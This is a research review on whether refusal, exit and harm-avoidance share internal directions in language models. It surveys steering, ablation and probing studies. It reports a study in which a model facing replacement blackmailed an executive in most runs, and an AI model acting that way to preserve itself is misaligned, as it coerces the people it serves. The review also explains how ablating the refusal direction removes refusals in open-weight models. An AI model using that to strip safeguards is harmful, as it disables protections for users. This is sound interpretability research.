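# Whether refusal, exit and harm-avoidance share internal representations in language models

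## The three behaviours and what it would mean for them to share a representation

Developers use safety training to teach a language model how to behave around harm. After this training, a model will usually turn down a request for help with a crime (refusal). Some developers also let their models end a conversation (exit), which a model may do when someone keeps pressing for something harmful. Models increasingly work as agents too, sending emails, running code or editing files for users, and developers want them to choose actions that hurt nobody (harm-avoidance), even when a harmful action would get the job done.

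From the outside, refusal, exit and harm-avoidance look like expressions of a single disposition. Researchers can now test whether they share a representation by reading and altering the model's internal activity. The answer matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and edit. A 2024 study found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses, so users can edit refusal out of these models. The edit also removes exit and harm-avoidance if they depend on the same representation. Otherwise, a model that no longer refuses may still leave or choose the harmless action.

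Researchers define these words differently. Refusal here means declining, in words, to do what the user asks. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) also count replies that quietly steer the conversation away from the user's goal. Much of the work on model internals uses a narrower definition. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, for example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Exit, which Ensign and colleagues call "bail", means leaving the conversation by a means that the developer or experimenter has provided, such as a tool call. Harm-avoidance means choosing a harmless action over a harmful one, whether or not anyone has asked for harm. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reduced it to a choice between two buttons, one that deletes the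 user's poems and the photos of their children and one that turns on a desk lamp.

One user can elicit refusal, exit and harm-avoidance from the same model. Suppose he asks a chat model to write a threatening message to a former colleague. The model says it won't help, which is a refusal. He rewords the request, insults the model and asks again. On the fifth attempt, the model calls the tool that closes the conversation, which is an exit. He then uses the same model as an agent with access to his email account, and tells it only to get the colleague to answer by tonight. The agent could send a threat or a polite reminder, and it sends the reminder, which is harm-avoidance. He didn't ask for harm this time, and the model neither refused nor exited, so it avoided harm only through its choice of action.

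A model can also show one of these behaviours without another. It may refuse fifty times and never leave, or it may do what the user asks and then leave, which counts as a no-refusal exit. One would expect all three behaviours to depend on harm recognition, the model's internal representation that a request or situation is harmful, as distinct from what it then does. But the chat model encounters harm in the wording of a request, while the agent has to infer that an action is harmful when nobody has described it that way. This is some reason to doubt that a representation found with one kind of prompt will cover the other.

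### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer adds the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. A token's state at a given layer is therefore a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some concept or behaviour varies.

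The commonest way to find one is difference-in-means. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, records the activation h for each prompt at the same layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

With harmful requests as set A and harmless ones as set B, this gives the vector that Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction. The name is slightly more specific than the method supports, because the two sets differ in how harmful they are as well as in how the model responds. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions might stand for "harm" or "danger". Comparing exit with refusal makes the problem worse. If the same harmful prompts trigger both, a refusal direction and an exit direction built from those prompts and the same harmless ones will be the same vector, whatever the model does internally. *What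 drives LLM bail*, a small study of Gemma 3 12B, avoided this by contrasting leaving with staying only among conversations where the model had complied, and refusing with complying only among those where it stayed. Each of the resulting directions still affected both behaviours.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, h′ = h + αr̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one and the coefficient α sets how hard to push. Ablation takes the direction away:

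h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

The dot product r̂·h measures how much of h lies along r̂. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Writing the same subtraction into the model's weights makes it permanent and produces a refusal-ablated model. Practitioners call this practice abliteration.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, put the chance level for 2,304 dimensions at about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.12 can indicate a real but very weak relation.

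A difference-in-means vector combines everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these differences. They are networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, each with its own direction. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known example, in which Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until their model's replies centred on the bridge. Researchers can steer or ablate a feature like any other direction. However, the labels people attach to features can be unreliable. Tagliabue and colleagues looked for pain among labelled features in three models and found that those marked "pain and suffering" often encoded something else.

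### A two-dimensional example

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how removing refusal could disturb exit. Let r̂ = (1, 0) be the refusal direction and h = (5, 2) the activation on some harmful request. Suppose a later part of the model computes an exit score e·h, where the vector e is the exit readout, and a higher score makes the model more likely to leave.

If e = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Ablation turns h into (0, 2), and the score drops to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, a fall of about two thirds, even though the cosine between r̂ and e is only 0.6. If the model leaves whenever the score passes 3, it now stays, and an observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that refusal and exit were the same thing. With e = (0, 1), the score is 2 both before and after ablation. With e = (−0.6, 0.8), the refusal component counts against leaving, so ablation raises the score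 from −1.4 to 1.6.

The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. An activation of (1, 5), which might come from an insult that contains no harmful request, has the same starting score of 4.6 on the readout (0.6, 0.8), but ablation lowers it only to 4. A single percentage for "how much exit survives the removal of refusal" therefore depends on both the model's geometry and the choice of test conversations.

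Removing one of two perpendicular directions is guaranteed to leave the other unchanged only at the point of removal, because later layers are non-linear and take the whole activation as input. Suppose the next layer adds to the second coordinate any amount by which the first exceeds 3. Then (5, 2) becomes (5, 4), and the exit readout (0, 1) gives 4. If the first coordinate is ablated before that layer, there is no excess to add and the readout gives 2. The exit score has halved even though the two directions have a cosine of zero. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in real models, where ablating either of two refusal directions built to be perpendicular weakened the other in later layers. The paper proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet only if ablating either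 one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

### Four things "shared" can mean

The claim that refusal, exit and harm-avoidance "share a representation" could mean any of four things, each of which leads to different predictions.

| What is shared | Cosine between the two directions | Effect on exit of ablating refusal | Double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same direction | Near 1 | Exit disappears too | Impossible |
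| Overlapping directions | Above chance in size, short of 1 | Exit weakens, or grows if the cosine is negative | Possible once the overlap is subtracted |
| A common upstream cause, separate outputs | Uninformative | None; ablating the upstream signal weakens both | Possible at the outputs |
| Only the prompts that trigger them | Near chance, if the prompt sets are matched | None | Possible, and no single upstream ablation weakens both |

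Researchers who only steer can easily miss the gap between the first two rows. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and typically found cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them raised refusal in nearly the same way, which suggests a single direction. But ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, while the model still refused requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

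A common upstream cause is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires finding the cause. *Finding features causally upstream of refusal* treats refusal as a three-step process in which the model computes a signal from the prompt, a direction carries that signal, and later layers turn it into the text of a refusal. Exit could branch off before or after the second step. Harm recognition is the obvious candidate for the branching point. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal in two chat models, and the harm features causally affected the refusal features. Persona, the character that a chat model plays, is another candidate, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal downstream of it.

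Refusal and exit could be correlated without sharing a representation, simply because their triggers occur together. The user in the example both asked for something harmful and insulted the model. If refusal responds to the request and exit to the insults, the two will be correlated across thousands of such conversations even if they have no internal connection. Behavioural correlations cannot rule out this explanation, but interventions can, although each kind of intervention has its own weakness.

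Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a direction, which it does not if it survives the direction's removal. Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but a direction that produces a behaviour need not be the one that represents it. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that steering harmless requests along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction produced refusals, so a test that counted only refusals could not have distinguished the two directions. When the researchers instead asked the model whether the request could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed the answer, while steering along the refusal direction generally did not.

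The best evidence for separate representations is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes refusal but not exit and another changes exit but not refusal. A single dissociation could arise because one behaviour is easier to disturb. *What drives LLM bail* reports a double dissociation, obtained by steering exit with a single sparse autoencoder feature and subtracting that feature's component from the refusal direction. According to the write-up, however, the exit steering began only after the model had replied to the harmful request, so it could not have changed that reply. The more informative result is that steering refusal during the first reply left the later choice to stay or leave largely unchanged.

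Every such result also needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because steering hard enough in any direction disturbs a model. Two results from Tagliabue and colleagues show how much this comparison can change the interpretation. They steered a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model along a direction that separates descriptions of pain from matched controls. Offered the photos and the lamp, the model deleted the photos 83 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent under random directions and never without steering. In a choice closer to refusal, between a button that carries out a harmful request and another that declines it, the model chose to carry it out 60 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent under random directions and 9 per cent without steering. Much of the second effect is therefore not specific to the pain direction.

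### Reading a direction and controlling with it

Many claims about what a model represents rest on probes. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers fit to activations to predict a label such as "harmful" or "about to leave". They usually measure its quality by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. High AUCs are common, but they are weak evidence that the probed direction controls the model's behaviour. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the exit readout is (0, 1), and the conversations the model leaves all happen to have a larger first coordinate than those it stays in. A probe on the refusal direction would then predict exit perfectly, even though ablating that direction would have no effect on exit.

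Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places and people, and from the fifth layer on a probe could tell invented from real with an AUC of 1.000. They built two directions that each made this distinction almost perfectly but were nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11. Both were also nearly perpendicular to the direction that makes the model decline to answer (cosines of 0.12 and −0.06). Adding one of them cut fabricated answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent, while adding the other, which came from difference-in-means, made fabrication more common. Because so many directions can detect the same fact, finding one is little evidence of which of them, if any, the model acts on.

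In the same study, one direction could be used both to predict whether the model would wrap its output in code formatting and to prevent this. Adding the direction stopped the formatting on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. But a second direction for formatting, built from activations, was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. The study concludes that the angle between a detecting and a controlling direction does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

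Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truthfulness probe into sparse autoencoder features. The probe was for Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. On held-out statements, the features high on both measures flipped 12 per cent and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent, so the probe-only features had some effect on the answers.

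*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment across several models and layers. In 59 of 60 combinations, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for changing it. Directions closer to the difference in means tended to be better for steering. This is mildly reassuring for research on refusal, which mostly uses difference-in-means, but less so for arguments that infer what drives the model's choices from a successful harm probe. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared two directions from the same layer and autoencoder with equal probe fit, and only one succeeded at steering.

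In one test of harm-avoidance, a direction that predicted the model's choice did not clearly control it. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* put Gemma 3 12B in a scenario where it faced replacement and could blackmail an executive. By the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could predict its choice with an AUC of about 0.74. Steering against the probe's direction lowered the blackmail rate only from 67 per cent to between 53 and 60 per cent, which was within the noise of 15 to 20 runs per condition. Ablating the direction brought blackmail to zero, but the outputs were gibberish. A second direction did shift the rate while the text stayed coherent, and its cosine similarity with the first was about 0.75. The two differed in layer and strength as well as in content, so it is unclear why only the second worked. Still, a cosine similarity of 0.75 between a refusal direction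 and an exit direction would not by itself show that steering along one affects the other behaviour.

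## The refusal direction and how many kinds of refusal it covers

Most research on what happens inside a model when it refuses builds on Arditi and colleagues, who concluded that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models. Later studies reproduce the basic effect but differ on how many directions there are. They also examine whether a model declines to help with a crime in the same way that it declines to guess at something it doesn't know. The answers affect any comparison with exit or harm-avoidance, because if refusal has several representations, exit could share one of them but not the others.

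### One direction in thirteen models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful instructions from public safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They did this at every layer and at each token between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply, then tested each vector on 32 more prompts of each type. They kept the vector whose ablation reduced refusal most, out of those that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and barely changed its replies to harmless requests when ablated.

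They then tested the chosen direction on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful instructions in ten categories such as harassment, fraud and malware. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction cut the refusal rate, which fell from 95 to 1 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

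These rates count stock phrases, so Arditi and colleagues also used a separate classifier to check whether each reply contained harmful material. After ablation, it still classified 15 per cent of Llama 3 8B's replies as safe, although only 1 per cent contained a refusal phrase. When an edited Llama 3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, its reply began with an offer to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Phrase-matching doesn't count that reply as a refusal, although it didn't give the user what he asked for. Phrase-matching also misclassifies some replies. On a test set that is hard to judge, Joad and colleagues found that it agreed with the human consensus on 90 per cent of replies, compared with 96 per cent for a trained classifier.

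### What "necessary and sufficient" establishes

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because ablating it stopped refusals and adding it produced them. However, they had selected the direction for these same two effects, using other prompts. Their result therefore shows that such a direction exists and carries over to new requests of the same type, and they describe it as more of an existence proof. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the effects, since scores on most ability benchmarks hardly changed.

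Adding the refusal direction to harmless prompts induced refusal more strongly in some models than in others. When selecting the direction, Arditi and colleagues measured the log-odds that a reply would open with a word typical of refusals. With the direction added, the average was 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, near certainty, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, about even odds.

Whether the model needed the refusal direction in order to refuse depended on context. Llama 2 comes with a default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that tells the model to be safe. With this prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 23 per cent of 159 test requests, against 80 per cent without it. The edit stops the model from adding anything to its activations along the refusal direction, so the system prompt must have worked through some other mechanism. The same system prompt had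 little effect on Qwen models, which suggests that this other mechanism is stronger in some models than in others.

Neither test shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues also found it in base models, which have only learned to predict text and do not refuse harmful requests. In those models it presumably represents something else, perhaps harm, and safety training may then connect refusal to it. But in another experiment, they took a gibberish string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply and appended it to harmful requests. The activation along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. The requests were still harmful, so in this case the direction tracked whether the model was about to refuse, though the experiment used only one string and one small model.

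The tests also don't show that this is the only direction that would pass them. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (4, 4), a harmless one produces (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 5. Ablating the direction (1, 0) from the harmful activation leaves (0, 4), which adds up to 4, so the model complies. Adding 6 units of the same direction to the harmless activation gives (6, 0), so the model refuses. By these tests, (1, 0) is necessary and sufficient for refusal, and so are (0, 1) and every direction between the two.

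### Many directions for the same refusals

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such alternatives in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Instead of subtracting averages, they started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal more likely and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests. A further condition kept the answers to harmless requests as they were. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. An N-dimensional cone contains every vector of the form

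λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

and the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between two axes, and in three it is the space in the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative coefficients because a vector pointing the opposite way would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

In all the models they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal. They checked each cone by ablating 256 randomly sampled directions from it, one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and in Gemma 2 2B the results were markedly worse beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider. The residual stream has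 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A cone does not imply that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In the example with (4, 4), a single rule about the sum of the coordinates makes a whole quarter-plane of directions pass both tests. To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues applied their standard of representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. This is stricter than requiring the two directions to be at right angles.

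They added a penalty for such changes to their search and still found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each weakened refusal clearly more than a random vector did, although those found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, each direction added to the ablation weakened refusal further, and ablating four or more together weakened it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

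Wollschläger and colleagues give good evidence for separate refusal directions, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Two directions could feed the same later step even if removing one doesn't affect the other. In a space with thousands of other coordinates, the two axes in the example would come very close to passing the test, because removing one doesn't change the other's value. Removing both would also lower the sum further than removing either one alone. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions on the same target replies, which they had generated by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

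### Different directions for different refusals

All of these experiments concern refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. Four of the eleven kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared are unrelated to safety. In these, the model declines because the request is incomplete, has no definite answer, requires an ability the model lacks (such as drawing a picture) or treats the model as a human. The researchers studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen 7B.

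The cosines between the eleven directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they vary widely. In Gemma, they range from 0.92, between the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes, to −0.06, between those for incomplete requests and for a set designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same kind have cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. Joad and colleagues also checked the prompts' subject matter and found that every kind covered many topics.

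*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, using 213 sets of four matched prompts, each set on a shared topic. One prompt in each set calls for a refusal because the model can't know the answer, such as a request for an invented person's phone number. Another calls for a refusal on safety grounds, such as a request for a real private individual's number. The other two are controls that keep the wording but change the target so that the model can answer. Subtracting the model's activations on these controls gives one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. In six models, three of which had additional training in both kinds of refusal, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

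Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the line halfway between the two directions and a remainder, and report that the shared part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This length adds no information beyond the cosine, because for two vectors of length one it is always √((1 + cos)/2), which gives 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79. It can also make the directions look more alike than they are, since two perpendicular directions would give 0.71.

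Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, with very different results. Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.71 between knowledge and safety refusals. Joad and colleagues found cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 between their general safety direction and the four kinds of refusal unrelated to safety. When they instead built the safety direction from the same collection of prompts as those four, the cosines were 0.55 to 0.72. The choice of prompts evidently affects the cosine as much as the kind of refusal does. The topics in the matched study include access to personal data and abuse of computer systems, so a model may represent the knowledge prompts as suspicious as well as unanswerable, which would bring the two directions closer together.

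Son and colleagues also tested whether a probe for one kind of refusal works on the other. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, about as good as on safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. They infer that the safety direction contains more of the shared refusal signal. But the knowledge probe may mostly detect invented names. Galeone and colleagues, in the work on Gemma 2 2B described earlier, found that directions separating invented from real entities were nearly perpendicular to the one that made the model decline. A probe that detected invented names would do very well on knowledge prompts, as this one did (95 to 96 per cent), and would be little use on requests about real people.

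### Why steering and ablation disagree

Steering along any of these directions does nearly the same thing, which is odd if they differ so much. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering along any of the eleven directions, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of each kind.

Part of this agreement arises because strong steering makes the model refuse nearly everything. At a lower strength, steering Gemma along the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47 per cent of the harmless prompts, while the hate-speech direction made it refuse all of them. In Qwen, even strong steering along the incomplete-request direction left the refusal rate at about 50 per cent, where it had started. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' effects are nearly identical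 at high strength but distinguishable at moderate strength.

Their explanation for the remaining agreement is a core of features that all refusals share, plus features specific to each kind. Some simple algebra shows what this would imply. Write the direction for kind k as

d_k = s + t_k

where s is the shared part and t_k the specific part. Suppose the specific parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to s and to one another, and that only s determines whether the model refuses. The cosine between any two directions is then

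cos = |s|² / (|s|² + |t|²)

which comes to 0.5 if the shared and specific parts are equally long. Steering along any d_k adds some amount of s, so a hard enough push always ends in refusal. Ablation can't be turned up in the same way. If a request of another kind j has the activation s + t_j, ablating d_k removes only a fraction of s equal to the cosine. With a cosine of 0.5, half of s survives, and that may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging the directions for many kinds makes their specific parts mostly cancel, and ablating the average removes s completely from a request of any kind in the mix.

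The results in Gemma partly fit this account. Joad and colleagues took 227 requests of all kinds that the model normally refuses and ablated one direction at a time. Ablating the direction for help with crimes turned 14 per cent of the refusals into compliance, and ablating any of the other ten turned no more than 4 per cent. Ablating a direction derived from mixed prompts turned 81 per cent in the best of several runs, but the average ranged from 43 to 79 per cent depending on how they sampled the prompts. Even in the best run, about 59 per cent of the refusals unrelated to safety remained, so the mixed direction did not capture everything that such refusals rely on.

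Ablating a safety direction also leaves some refusals in place. Afterwards, Gemma refused between 0 and 15 per cent of requests in most safety categories, but it still refused 34 per cent of incomplete requests and 45 per cent of each of the other three kinds unrelated to safety. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose test requests that Gemma had refused, and the other two models may never have refused some of them, even before ablation. After ablation, Llama and Qwen refused only 11 and 15 per cent of the incomplete requests, well below the 30 to 50 per cent that the paper gives for requests unrelated to safety. Llama also still refused 43 per cent of the requests in one safety category, which suggests that safety refusals are not cleanly separate from other refusals in every model.

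The evidence for the shared core comes from sparse autoencoders. For each of the eleven kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked about 16,000 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. The overlap is striking, but the lists are long. The steering experiments used only ten features per kind, and many lower-ranked features may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Most of the kinds were also compared against the same harmless prompts, which would make the lists more similar.

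It is also unclear what the shared features represent. A language model labelled each one from the prompts that activated it most. One feature's label was about commissioning harmful public messages when the prompts came from all the datasets together, but about unsupported media when they came only from requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may encode something general about requests the model shouldn't fulfil, or it may respond to several unrelated things.

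### Removing one kind of refusal and not another

If different kinds of refusal share a core, it should be hard to remove one without weakening the others. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this in Gemma 2 9B with refusals of harmful requests and refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. The researchers fitted a direction to each kind, using ten prompts per category, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. They then switched off the 250 autoencoder features most associated with each direction and counted refusals on about 20 prompts of each kind.

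Switching off the harm-related features reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusal of questions about the model's instructions at 100 per cent. Switching off the other group reduced refusal of those questions to 35 per cent and left refusal of harmful requests at 95 per cent. By these figures, the result is a double dissociation, meaning that each group mainly affected one kind of refusal. Switching off random features had no effect.

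The counts, however, relied on characteristic phrases. When a language model rated each reply for compliance from 0 to 5, the results were less clear-cut.

| Features switched off | Requests tested | Change in compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-related | Harmful | +0.85 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| Harm-related | About the model's instructions | +0.05 | −0.25 to 0.35 |
| Instruction-related | About the model's instructions | +0.20 | −0.15 to 0.55 |
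| Instruction-related | Harmful | +0.05 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

The interval for the instruction-related features on their own kind of request includes zero, so one half of the double dissociation is uncertain on this measure. The intervention mainly changed the wording of the replies. Before it, 65 per cent of the replies to these questions were formal refusals and 35 per cent were deflections, in which the model avoids answering without saying no. Afterwards, 40 per cent were formal refusals, 50 per cent were deflections and 10 per cent were neither. A count of refusal phrases shows a large drop in refusal, although the model disclosed little more than before.

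Khindkar and Povarova also ran the test in reverse, by holding each group of features at a high level while the model answered 50 ordinary questions. The model refused eight times with the harm-related features held high and seven times with the instruction-related features, but never in 150 attempts with random features. The effects are specific to the chosen features but small. On the compliance scale, the interval for the instruction-related features again contains zero (−1.90 to 0.10).

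### Deciding to refuse and choosing the words

The wording of refusals changed in all three studies that compare kinds of refusal. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all the refusals they classified cited the model's limitations. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model answered that it was an AI and couldn't steal from anyone. When they steered it along the general safety direction, all of its refusals cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was still the most common reason under the human-treatment direction, at 48 per cent.

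To check that topic didn't explain this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the 32 prompts used to derive a direction, keeping their subject but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering along the new direction raised refusals citing ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six rewritings shifted the stated reason towards the intended one, though the three aimed at safety shifted it in only four to seven replies.

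Khindkar and Povarova measured how the model's wording changed as they added increasing amounts of the harmful-minus-harmless direction on ten questions about its own instructions. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time. One reply that had begun by introducing the model as an open AI assistant became a statement that it would not help with anything illegal or harmful.

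The medians rose from 1.02 to 11.32. They show the change better than the averages because a single unusual reply accounts for much of the starting average. Some of the increase reflects stiffer phrasing rather than talk of danger, since the word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". The effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma 2 2B (from 1.72 to 6.37), but only at low strength and at one of the four layers the researchers tried. In the reverse experiment, adding the instruction-related direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

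Son and colleagues propose that these events follow a "commit-then-specify" order, in which the model first commits to refusing through a shared component and later layers specify the reason. In support, they found that when both kinds of refusal were projected onto a direction specific to knowledge refusals, the two kinds separated only in the last few layers. They also found that the shared direction makes "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "yes" and "sure". The direction for the difference between the two kinds makes words about law and privacy more likely on the safety side, and words about availability and current information more likely on the knowledge side.

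Two results fit the commit-then-specify order less well. The asymmetry between the probes was already present in early layers, so the model must have some information about the type of refusal long before the supposed specification stage. Khindkar and Povarova also found that their two groups of features were most clearly separated at layer 20 of Gemma's 42. At layer 31, switching off the harm-related features affected both kinds of refusal, and many of the features there concerned apologies and warnings. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to converge on common language late in the network, where commit-then-specify predicts that they diverge. Neither result settles the order, because the interval for the spillover only just excludes zero (0.05 to 1.35) and the two studies measured different things.

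### Similar effects from different directions

In these studies, directions that are close together can have similar or different effects, and so can directions that are far apart. In Gemma, the directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous are almost perpendicular, yet steering strongly along either one makes the model refuse nearly everything. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are almost parallel, but ablating the first undid 0.4 per cent of refusals and ablating the second undid 14 per cent. Splitting each direction into shared and specific parts cannot explain these two figures, because the directions have a cosine of 0.92, so ablating one should remove most of what the other contributes. Adding the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse every test prompt, while removing it changed almost nothing, so the direction is sufficient for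 refusal but not necessary.

Ablation results also depend on the prompts used to build the direction. Joad and colleagues built two directions for Gemma from different samples of the same safety dataset. Ablating one undid 2 per cent of the model's refusals, and ablating the other undid 76 per cent. A researcher who tested only the first direction might have concluded that Gemma doesn't need a refusal direction.

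Refusal and exit could therefore share a core representation even if a refusal direction and an exit direction have a low cosine similarity. Comparing the two behaviours requires ablating directions derived from several prompt samples, and steering at strengths well below the point where the model always refuses or leaves. It also requires a measure that distinguishes a model that has stopped refusing from one that has only stopped using the usual refusal phrases.

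## Recognising harm and refusing it as separate steps

When ablation stops a model from refusing, the model may no longer represent requests as harmful, or it may still do so but no longer act on that information. Several studies support a two-step account, in which the model first represents a request as harmful and a later process turns part of that representation into a refusal. If so, ablation could disable the second step and leave the first intact, and exit and harm-avoidance could still use the model's recognition of harm.

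### Two positions in the prompt

The developer's template for a chat model adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words to mark the end of the user's turn. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that models refused harmful requests much less often without these tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those positions. The paper therefore compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

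The researchers separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to those for other requests that the model answered. Refused harmless requests showed the same switch. The activations therefore group by harm at the first position and by whether the model will refuse at the second.

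The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position, and the refusal direction comes from the second position. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does, as one would expect if several kinds of recognised harm led to the same response.

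### Asking the model about harm

In the test described earlier, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". The slides for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* illustrate the test with two requests.

| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
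| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

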